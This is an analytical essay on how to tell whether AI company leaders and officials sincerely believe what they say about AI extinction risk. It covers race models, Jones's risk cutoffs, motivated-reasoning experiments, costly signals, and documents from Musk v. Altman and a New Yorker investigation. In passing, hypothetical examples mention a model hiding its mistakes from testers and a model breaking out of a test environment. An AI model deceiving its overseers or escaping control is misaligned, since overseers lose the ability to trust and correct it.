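The teams in this model are unbiased and know exactly how dangerous their choices are, yet they still produce a large risk that all of them would like to avoid. A dangerous race between governments is therefore weak evidence that their officials are deceiving themselves. The model exaggerates the pressure to race because no team can drop out or sign a treaty. It may also understate that pressure, because it assumes that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and some officials may hate a rival enough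 to prefer the disaster.

### How much risk an unbiased government might accept

The two-state game treats a tied race that everyone survives as no better than mutual restraint, which leaves out the wealth and medicine that AI might bring. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely get higher payoffs in each round than two who both develop it safely. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect a payoff of 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding ruin. Two unsafe players therefore have the higher expected payoff until the risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent.

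The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for such benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who wants the greatest total well-being and can either use advanced AI or do without it. Using it brings a one-time risk, δ, that everyone dies. The planner should go ahead if δ is below

δ* = 1 − U0/U1

where U0 is total well-being without AI and U1 is total well-being with AI if humanity survives.

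Jones assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, incomes either grow by 10 per cent a year or immediately become infinite. He also considers AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He values a year of life at about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is about 1, each doubling of income adds roughly the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or 3, extra income soon adds very little, and even infinite wealth makes life only somewhat better. The table gives the highest extinction risk that the planner should accept.

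| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make such a difference because they offset a risk of death with more years of life. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money, but she may accept a real chance of dying soon in return for a good chance of living another hundred years.

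These results show that accepting some risk of extinction need not be a sign of bias. Two officials could agree that AI will bring 10 per cent growth, leave death rates unchanged and carry a 4 per cent risk of extinction. An official who thinks γ is 2 should approve it, while one who thinks γ is 3 should not. If Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent described the same one-time risk, the risk would be far too high for either official. But if AI halved the death rate, both should accept it.

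Differences in wealth can also divide governments. With γ at 2, Jones's formula puts the highest acceptable risk at about 10 per cent for a country that consumes half as much per person as the United States, compared with 4.9 per cent for the United States, because the poorer country gains more from growth and has less to lose. A country that shared the danger but received none of the benefits should accept no risk. Governments that agreed on the probability of extinction could therefore still reasonably disagree about whether to take the risk.

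Giving more weight to the future can make the planner either more or less cautious. With γ at 2 and infinite income, Jones finds that it lowers the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would cost more future lives. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from about 30 to 91 per cent, because so many future people would live longer. The planner would then accept a nine in ten chance of extinction, which may be a better reason to doubt the assumptions than to take the gamble.

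Jones says he did not set out to decide whether to shut AI down, and he lists important omissions. His model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, since survivors can rebuild and have children. Those people should accept less risk than the table suggests.

Jones also compares using AI with never using it, although governments could instead delay it while researchers make it safer. Suppose the risk is 4 per cent today and would be 1 per cent after five years of work. A planner with a cut-off of 4.9 per cent would accept either risk, but should still wait if losing five years of benefits would be less bad than the extra 3 percentage points of extinction risk. An official who cites these cut-offs to justify racing would also have to show that waiting would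 not make AI much safer, or that a rival would use the delay to build it first.

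## How to test for motivated reasoning

Honest people with different starting beliefs, or priors, can read the same evidence and disagree more afterwards than they did before. This creates the identification problem, in which a self-deceived official looks just like an honest one.

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, are estimating the chance that their company's training methods will eventually produce an AI that nobody can control. Based on their past experience, Ana puts it at 20 per cent and Ben at 2 per cent. Then they read a report of a model hiding its mistakes from testers. Both think such a report is three times as likely if the methods are dangerous as if they are safe. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each of them should triple the odds, which takes Ana to about 43 per cent and Ben to about 6. The gap between them grows from 18 percentage points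 to 37 even though both have reasoned correctly.

A third engineer, Cara, has had the same experience as Ana, so her evidence also supports 20 per cent. But she owns shares in the company, and without noticing it she cuts the odds of danger to about a twelfth of what they should be. Like Ben, she says 2 per cent before the report and 6 per cent after it. Their answers will keep matching however many more reports they read. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows that in a natural mathematical model of motivated reasoning, every biased person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person with different priors who would draw the same conclusion from any evidence. Comparing how optimists and pessimists about AI react to news therefore can't show which of them is biased.

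### Experiments on unwelcome news

Unlike people who watch executives from outside, experimenters can randomly assign which result each person hopes for. In a 1992 experiment described in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some believed that a change meant they were ill, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed. People for whom this was bad news waited longer before accepting it, were more likely to test the strip again, and rated the test as less accurate.

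Ditto and Lopez found the same pattern when people judged someone else. Participants read unflattering information about a student's intelligence on a series of cards and could stop as soon as they had made up their minds. According to Decision Science News, participants who didn't like the student stopped turning over cards sooner than those who did.

These results are consistent with an executive questioning every alarming safety test and accepting the reassuring ones, but an unbiased person might also treat the two kinds of result differently. Suppose one person in a hundred has a deficiency, and a test detects 95 per cent of cases but also gives a false alarm to 5 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only a 16 per cent chance of having the deficiency, so she should test again, while someone who tests negative is almost certainly healthy and has little reason to.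 Participants who assumed they were healthy could have doubted the strip for this reason, and an executive who has seen a hundred models behave well could reasonably doubt the first report of one that didn't.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler described an experiment designed to rule out this explanation based on priors. He asked Americans factual questions on which their political party might prefer one answer. One question gave the rate of murders and manslaughters in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million Americans, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler expected Republicans to prefer a high answer and Democrats a low one. Participants gave the number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was greater, or less, than their guess.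 The message came from a source chosen at random from two, one that always told the truth and one that always lied. Participants estimated the chance that the message was true, and more accurate answers improved their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

An unbiased person learns nothing about the source from such a message. She has just said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess, so she should expect the honest source to say "greater" half the time, and the dishonest one too. Whatever she already believed about crime is contained in her guess. Thaler's model of a biased person adds one term to Bayes' rule:

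log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × m

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the honest source would send this message divided by the probability that the dishonest one would. In this experiment it is 1, so its logarithm is 0. If people trust "greater" more than "less", the difference must come from φ × m, where m is how much a person would prefer the message to be true and φ is how far her preferences sway her.

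Thaler analysed the answers of 987 people who passed attention checks. On nine political topics, including gun laws, climate change and racial discrimination, they rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The standard error was 0.6 points, and the effect was clear on eight of the nine topics individually. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. On the political topics, people also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true ones that would have corrected them. A second experiment a year later confirmed the findings.

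The test depends on people reporting their guesses honestly and understanding the rules, and Thaler found little sign that dishonesty or confusion explained the results. The test measures a group's average bias, so an effect of 9 points across hundreds of people can't show which of them are biased, or whether a particular chief executive is.

The test also needs questions with known answers, because nobody can truthfully tell an executive that her estimate of extinction risk is too low. A researcher could instead ask her to guess something testers have already measured, such as how often her company's latest model cheated on a set of tasks, and then tell her the answer was higher or lower. If executives as a group trusted "lower" more than "higher", and outsiders did not, this would be good evidence that their stake was affecting their judgment. Persuading chief executives to take part would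 be the hard step.

### How common is it?

Thaler's precautions are unusual. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two far more common designs. In "outcome switching", everyone reads about the same research methods, but the researchers vary the conclusion that the methods supposedly led to. In "party cues", everyone reads the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it. If people think less of the methods when they dislike the conclusion, or less of the information when they dislike the party, researchers tend to infer that motivation was responsible.

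In an outcome-switching experiment on AI, researchers could describe a safety test to a group of executives, telling half that it found a model safe and the other half that it found the model dangerous. If the second half rated the test as sloppier, they might be protecting their shares. But an executive with good grounds for thinking the model safe should doubt a test that found otherwise, just as she would doubt a thermometer that read 30°C in a snowstorm. Switching the outcome changes both how welcome the result is and how plausible it is. Party cues have a similar flaw, because people may sincerely think their own side is more reliable. Both designs violate the excludability assumption, which requires the experimenter's intervention to affect people's answers only through their motives.

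In 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a related criticism of research on motivated reasoning about climate change. They argued that people who reject the scientific consensus may want the truth as much as anyone else but trust different sources, and that most studies can't distinguish this from a wish to reach a particular conclusion. The distinction matters because a different messenger might persuade someone who distrusts the first one, but wouldn't persuade someone who dislikes the conclusion.

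Experiments that do better in this respect have given mixed results. Thaler lists three earlier papers in which people responded more to good news than to bad, and five that found no such effect. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that past research doesn't justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. There is also little support for the suspicion that clever people are more prone to motivated reasoning because they are better at making excuses. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the ideal.

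The experiments most relevant to AI may be those in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025). They rely on the fact that the order in which an unbiased person learns things shouldn't affect what she ends up believing. In the first study, people read reasons for and against a real ballot proposition and also learned which party's supporters tended to endorse it. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsement should have had more influence when they saw it first, but it didn't.

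In the second study, which did not involve parties, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against the proposition. Some learned their side before reading the information and others afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing for the proposition were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. Among those who learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. The students who read a lawsuit's papers after learning which side they would play showed the same bias.

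Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians, activists and other elites may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, because they spend their time arguing. The same would apply to a chief executive who defends her company every week and a campaigner who attacks it. But the people in the experiment were not executives or campaigners, and someone who argues for a living may also have learned to anticipate the other side's best points.

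### Private documents and public statements

Outside the laboratory, the most direct method is to compare an organisation's internal documents with its public statements. The best-known example is a study of the oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 global temperature forecasts, dating from 1977 to 2003. The researchers compared each forecast with the warming that followed and counted it as accurate if the two differed by no more than the margin of statistical uncertainty.

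Ten of the 16 forecasts (63 per cent) passed. When the researchers allowed for errors in the forecasts' assumptions about carbon dioxide and other influences on the climate, 12 passed (75 per cent). Counting each graph or table once, even if it contained several scenarios, raised the original figure to ten out of 12 (83 per cent). On average, ExxonMobil's scientists had predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists had. They had also predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000. That year the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming.

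The study is strong evidence that the company misled the public, but weaker evidence of what Raymond himself believed. He may have known that his scientists were right, which would make his statement a strategic misstatement. Or he may have persuaded himself that their models were unreliable, which would be motivated reasoning. Ignorance is less likely, because a briefing with one of the forecasts circulated widely among Exxon's managers in 1982. But documents written by other people can't establish what he believed 18 years later. Some of the forecasts were also public, since five of the 12 documents were published papers.

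Private documents can mislead in other ways. Opponents in a lawsuit choose which ones the court sees, and they have no reason to include emails in which an executive said what she says in public. Private writing also has an audience. A founder recruiting researchers who worry about extinction has a reason to sound worried in his emails to them, and a manager who wants a bigger safety budget has a reason to stress the danger when she writes to her board. If someone's private and public statements contradict each other, at least one was shaded to suit its audience, and the private one is usually more candid.

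### Changing stakes and different stakes

Another approach is to follow one person over time and see whether her opinion changes when her interests do. If a researcher stops thinking AI is dangerous after a company gives her shares, her critics will conclude that the shares changed her mind, but new evidence could also have done so. She may have watched several generations of models behave better than she had feared.

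Comparing someone whose stake has changed with similar people whose stake has not can help reveal motivated reasoning. Suppose a researcher's estimate of extinction risk fell from 20 to 10 per cent after she joined an AI company, while the estimates of similar researchers who stayed at universities fell from 20 to 15 per cent. New evidence could explain the five-point drop they all shared, and her new job might explain the other five points. But that further drop needn't be bias, because she may have learned something inside the company that the academics couldn't know, or taken the job because she was already becoming less worried. An employee's public statements can also change without any change in her beliefs, since companies tell their staff what they may say.

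Researchers can also compare groups, such as people who work for AI companies and people who don't. If the two groups give the same estimates, that counts against the idea that money drives the industry's opinions, although other shared influences could still bias both. A difference is harder to interpret. People who think AI is harmless, or who think it is dangerous and want to make it safe, are more likely to work on it than people who think it is a waste of time. Staff at AI companies also know more about the newest systems. Outsiders usually have a stake too, since an academic, for example, may compete with the industry for talent or depend on it for grants.

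An ideal experiment would give shares in AI companies to randomly chosen experts and, a year later, ask them to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Nobody seems likely to fund this, and the experts who received shares would work out which belief the shares were expected to encourage.

### Warnings and resignations

Costly signals avoid some of these difficulties because they reveal something about a belief without requiring anyone to know where it came from. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an executive does or doesn't believe AI could cause extinction. Suppose also that executives who believe it warn the public with probability 0.6, and that those who don't believe it do so with probability 0.3, for publicity or some other advantage. If the executive issues a warning, the observer should put the probability that she believes it at

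0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 67%

If issuing the warning means resigning or giving up shares, far fewer non-believers will do so. Suppose their probability of warning falls to 0.05 while the believers' stays at 0.6. The warning then raises the observer's estimate that the speaker is a believer to 0.6 / 0.65, or 92 per cent.

In practice, a large sacrifice deters believers too. The table adds a case in which only a fifth of them are willing to make it, and shows what an observer should conclude when someone stays silent. The last column is for an observer who started out more sceptical. All the numbers are invented.

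| What the executive does | Probability if she believes | Probability if she doesn't | Observer's estimate, starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a cheap warning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% | 33% |
| Gives a costly warning | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% | 75% |
| Gives a costly warning that most believers avoid | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% | 50% |
| Stays silent when warning is cheap | 0.4 | 0.7 | 36% | 12.5% |
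| Stays silent when warning is costly and most believers avoid it | 0.8 | 0.95 | 46% | 17% |

That is why Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement is stronger evidence about him than about the colleagues who stayed. The results depend on the second column of probabilities, which participants in this debate dispute. A critic who thinks that warnings sell products might put the probability that a non-believer warns at 0.55. A warning that required little sacrifice would then raise the probability that the speaker is a believer from 50 to only 52 per cent.

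These calculations estimate whether the executive believes in the danger, not whether the danger is real. Suppose people in her position come to believe in it with probability 0.55 if it is real and 0.45 if it isn't, because the evidence is hard to read. An observer starts with even odds on both questions, then sees her give the warning that only 5 per cent of non-believers would give. He should now be 92 per cent sure that she believes in the danger but only 54 per cent sure that it is real. Even if he were certain of her belief, he should be only 55 per cent sure that the danger is real, because people in her position are wrong almost as often as they are right.

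Outsiders can also easily misjudge how much a person or company has given up. An employee who gives up shares may expect to gain a book contract, a job at a charity or the admiration of her friends. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may have found that the model wasn't ready to sell. An act is a costly signal only if whoever does it loses more than they gain, counting benefits like these.

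### Bets and forecasts

People sometimes propose that anyone who expects extinction should bet on it, but the winner couldn't collect after an extinction. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay at once and for the pessimist to pay back a larger sum later if everyone is still alive. Suppose an optimist offers a worried researcher $100 today in return for $200 in ten years. If she could borrow $100 from a bank at 5 per cent a year, she would owe only $163 after ten years, and extinction would cancel that debt too. She should therefore refuse the bet even if she is certain of extinction. The optimist should offer it even if he privately agrees with her, since extinction would wipe out his savings wherever he kept them. Observers can therefore learn little about what either person believes from whether they are willing to bet.

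Forecasts of nearer events are more useful because someone can score them. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An executive who gives a 10 per cent chance that a model will break out of a test environment this year scores 0.81 if it happens, while a pessimist who gave 60 per cent scores 0.16. One event proves little, but if the executive made 50 such forecasts and nearly all her errors understated the risk, she would have to explain why. An honest forecaster can begin with a mistaken prior, but her errors should shrink as she sees her results, so a bias that lasts through years of feedback is much more suspicious than an early one.

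Scoring doesn't remove the motive, however. Thaler's participants could win money for accuracy and still favored their own party. The reward for a good score would also be tiny compared with the value of a chief executive's shares. And someone can be excellent at predicting next year's models but wrong about superintelligence, which may behave unlike anything forecasters have practised on.

### Mapping the arguments

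Researchers can study a disagreement without asking about motives. *Why They Disagree* uses several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. For each conclusion, the models list the premises behind it and sort them into facts about the present, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and look for where they conflict.

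There were 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. The next table shows which kinds of premise the arguments contained and which kinds led to the disagreements.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

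Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects many well-behaved AIs to contain a bad one, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

The study draws no conclusions about why anyone holds these views. It analyses the reasons people give in public, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. It also relies on language models to fill in unstated premises, which they did for 76 per cent of conclusions across all topics. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196. The sample is also limited to podcast guests, whom the host chose.

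Still, the map helps show where motivated reasoning could do the most damage. People with a stake can't easily deny a published test result, but they can choose among many forecasts and theories of how AI will develop. Honest people have the same choice, so disagreement over forecasts doesn't show that anyone is biased. The map would be more useful if researchers followed the same speakers for several years. Suppose an optimist says that AI is safe because models can't plan. If models learn to plan, and he then says that AI is safe because planning makes them easier to supervise, his conclusion probably didn't rest on the first premise. A pessimist who replaced each failed argument with a new one would deserve the same suspicion.

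### When a motive counts against a claim

Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. One version is the circumstantial ad hominem, in which someone rejects an argument because the person making it stands to gain from its acceptance. Two of the three researchers behind the Exxon study, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert input to lawsuits over climate change, and Supran told the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that the results were the "nail-in-the-coffin" for the company's defence. Dismissing the study for that reason would be fallacious, because the documents are public and anyone can repeat the calculations. Their involvement in the lawsuits is a good reason to repeat them, and to check whether the researchers left out any documents that didn't suit them.

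Motive matters more when a listener has to take someone's word. If an executive says that confidential tests found her company's model safe, nobody outside can inspect the tests, so the value of her statement as evidence depends on how likely she would be to make it if the tests had gone badly. If she would say the same thing whatever the tests found, her statement isn't evidence that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. Critics often mistakenly treat an interested party's reassurance as evidence of danger.

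Many statements about AI mix testimony with argument. An executive might argue that her company can correct a misbehaving model before it does harm, and support this by describing what happened inside the company last year. Listeners can judge her reasoning on its merits, but they should give her account of events less weight because she has a stake in it, or ask for the records of those events.

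MacCoun (1998) discusses four scientific norms identified by the sociologist Robert Merton, two of which are relevant here. Universalism holds that people should judge scientific work by impersonal criteria, regardless of who produced it. Disinterestedness requires researchers to set their own biases aside. Asking what shares an AI researcher owns is a reasonable way to enforce disinterestedness, but treating the answer as a refutation of the researcher's claims violates universalism. MacCoun also observes that people seldom make accusations of bias calmly. Their indignation can be a warning sign, since the accuser may also have something at stake.

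A further objection is that a critic can find a self-interested motive for anything an executive does. The critic can say that Dario Amodei is advertising his product if he warns of extinction, trying to avoid regulation if he sounds reassuring, and hiding what he knows if he says nothing. Each explanation is plausible, but a critic who is prepared to use all three has a theory that no behaviour could contradict. In terms of the earlier calculation, the critic thinks a self-interested executive is as likely to warn as to reassure, so he can't use either act to judge whether an executive is self-interested. His opponents can do the same to him by saying that he accuses executives because outrage attracts readers.

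The objection doesn't defeat every claim about motives. Jensen Huang's interests mostly favor playing down the risk, so a grave warning from him would count against the theory that he follows them. When a company has interests on both sides, a critic has to make a more specific prediction in advance. He might predict that the company will stress extinction to investors and play it down to legislators, or that its warnings will become stronger before it sells shares and weaken afterwards. If the company gave both audiences the same warning and kept giving it after the sale, he would have to give up that explanation.

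## What leaders said in private and before they had companies

Companies rarely publish documents that would show whether their leaders believe what they say in public. In 2026, a lawsuit and a magazine investigation revealed an unusual number of them, mostly from OpenAI. Together with older interviews and essays, these documents make it possible to check whether leaders' private statements matched their public ones, and whether either changed as the leaders' stakes grew.

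The lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business to make themselves rich. OpenAI answered that Musk had wanted a profit-making company too, as long as he controlled it, and that he was suing to help xAI, the competitor he launched in 2023. Each side published the emails and notes that supported its case.

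### The founders' emails

On 25 May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. A month later, Altman proposed a laboratory that would treat safety as a first-class requirement.

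This email to Musk fits the public warning Altman had given on his blog earlier that year, but it is weaker evidence of Altman's beliefs than it looks. Musk had compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman wanted his support. Someone who did not fear AI but hoped Musk would fund a laboratory might have written much the same thing. The blog post is better evidence because Altman wrote it for anyone to read.

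The email also shows that by May 2015 Altman had already adopted the argument that someone worse will build dangerous AI anyway. He had no AI company then, so he wasn't excusing one he already ran, but he may have found the argument attractive because he wanted to start one.

OpenAI's founders saw from the beginning that money could distort their judgment. In November 2015 Musk objected to a plan to give staff a non-profit salary plus shares in Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman ran. He thought the combination would muddle the staff's incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it.

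By 2017 they had realised they needed far more computing power than donations would buy. Donors other than Musk gave the non-profit just over $90 million in all, while Musk wrote in one email that the project "needs billions per year immediately or forget it", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a September 2017 phone call in which Musk discussed a new structure with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist. Sutskever suggested the new company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". Musk said they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

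Those notes are some of the best evidence of sincere worry in the case. Three founders were talking among themselves, and Sutskever offered existential risk as the company's reason to exist. Nobody asked whether the risk was real or remarked that it would impress investors. But Sutskever had some reason to please Musk, who was still OpenAI's largest donor. Musk cared about appearances as well as the danger. OpenAI says that during these negotiations he demanded a majority of the shares and told the others he wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

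### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained. While negotiating with Musk in 2017, he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and then turned to his own finances. Accounts of the wording differ. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, quotes a September entry in which Brockman asks, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, Musk's lawyer reads from an August entry in which Brockman says that the plan "would take me to" a billion dollars. Brockman is asking how to get rich in the first version, but could just be noting a side effect of the plan in the second. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth about $30 billion.

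In November 2017 Brockman considered whether to tell Musk that OpenAI was committed to staying a non-profit. He and Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a company that makes profits but also commits to a public purpose. Brockman wrote that if OpenAI became one three months later, "then it was a lie". Roytburg reports that Brockman and Altman had just given Musk that assurance. OpenAI denies that anyone lied to Musk, and points to a passage in which Brockman wrote that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

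On either account, the journal shows that he wanted money and knew he might be about to mislead a donor. He worried about misstating OpenAI's legal form, and none of the widely quoted entries suggests that he thought the danger of AI was small or invented. Musk's lawyers would have had some reason to quote such an entry, because it would have undermined the claim that OpenAI's founders cared about their mission.

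Brockman's position made motivated reasoning especially hard to detect. He believed that a profit-making company would raise the billions needed to build AGI well, and it would also make him rich. He could therefore pursue both the mission and the money without having to make a choice that would show which mattered more to him.

Brockman was more alert to the problem in Musk. After a conversation with Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, Brockman noted that Musk would not risk his personal fortune on the non-profit or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman asked, "then why not?" Brockman was privately applying the costly-signal test to his main donor. The test isn't decisive, because Musk had already given tens of millions of dollars, and someone who feared AI could still doubt that this non-profit would make it safer.

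### What the court left out

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the dangers of AI largely out of the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), an Associated Press report. Musk still said he had "extreme concerns" about AI, and when his lawyer asked for the worst case, he replied "that AI kills everyone". The judge told him not to make such statements again.

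On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed their mission or whether they believed in the danger that had inspired it. The exhibits are also limited evidence of those beliefs, because under the judge's restriction the jury might never have seen an email in which a founder dismissed the risk of extinction or admitted to fearing it.

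Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk announced that he was leaving. Achiam understood Musk to want to build AGI very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it, and told him in front of everyone that this was reckless. Musk called him a "jackass". Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, later gave Achiam a golden trophy shaped like a donkey, with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety.

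Brockman recalled Musk saying at the same meeting that he would not work on safety because catching up was most important, and that there was no purpose in "the sheep" dictating safety if "the wolves" did not. If these recollections are accurate, Musk was so afraid of AI in the wrong hands that he thought he could not risk being careful with it himself. Both witnesses had reasons to make Musk look bad, since Musk was suing Brockman, and Achiam testified that his own stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million.

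### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, the *New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, its sources included memos Sutskever had compiled and more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the article at length. He thought it was mostly fair but tended to make things look suspicious.

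The memos and notes mainly concern whether colleagues could trust Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", and the two reporters say neither collection contains a smoking gun. Sutskever and Amodei, who wrote the documents, were not neutral. Sutskever joined the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023, and Amodei left to found a competitor, though he made his notes before it existed.

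One episode supports the view that leaders exaggerate for money. In the summer of 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete with it. When the officials asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised to send one official proof but never did. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way. He allegedly exaggerated a rival's progress, not the chance of extinction, though a leader willing to do one might be willing to do the other.

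OpenAI's executives also discussed what staff called the "countries plan" to seek money from several governments, each of which would worry about being left out. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which refusing to pay would seem dangerous. Page Hedley, an ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired, was appalled. Brockman says he wasn't serious, but Hedley and others recalled the executives growing more excited until employees talked about quitting.

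Amodei was meanwhile trying to limit the race. OpenAI's charter promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. When OpenAI negotiated an investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He recalled that Altman denied the provision was there until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei's private conduct matched his public worries about racing, which suggests he held them sincerely.

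In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling systems smarter than people, and warned that failure might lead to "human extinction". It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, and one researcher said that most of this came from the oldest machines.

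Those percentages have different bases, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing it had in 2023 and kept acquiring more. Its computing would have had to grow tenfold for 2 per cent of it to equal what the company had promised. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

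Leike also called the announcement "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that talk of extinction could help keep researchers, apart from any effect on customers. Many of the best researchers were afraid of AI, and some had taken large pay cuts because they thought OpenAI was the responsible place to build it. A company that wanted to keep them had to sound afraid too. This would only work if the researchers' fear was genuine, so it counts against the idea that everyone at OpenAI was pretending.

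When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview people working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." "Existential safety" isn't a standard term. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon responded that the alignment team still exists and is one of the company's largest research programmes. At the trial, Zico Kolter (KTVU calls him Jeremy Kolter), a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, estimated that about 200 people there work on safety and said he had not seen the company put profit first. Roon's and Kolter's statements show that OpenAI does substantial safety work, but they don't explain why the superalignment team got so little of what OpenAI's leaders had promised it.

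### Stories about Zuckerberg and Page

In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner in 2014 and, with LeCun and other Facebook researchers, tried to persuade him that his fears about AI were misplaced. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Zuckerberg was as dismissive of those fears in private as he was in public two years later. That is evidence that he meant what he said in public and was not hiding alarm, though it can't show whether his business had shaped his opinion.

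Musk has often said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species, when Musk argued at a party that machines might destroy humanity. Published accounts date the argument to either 2013 or 2015. Musk is the main source for the story, and he also uses it to explain why he helped start a rival to Google.

If Page did say this and meant it, he fits neither the theory that leaders understate the risk nor the theory that they exaggerate it. He might have accepted that machines could replace people and minded less than Musk did. It may also have been a joke at a party.

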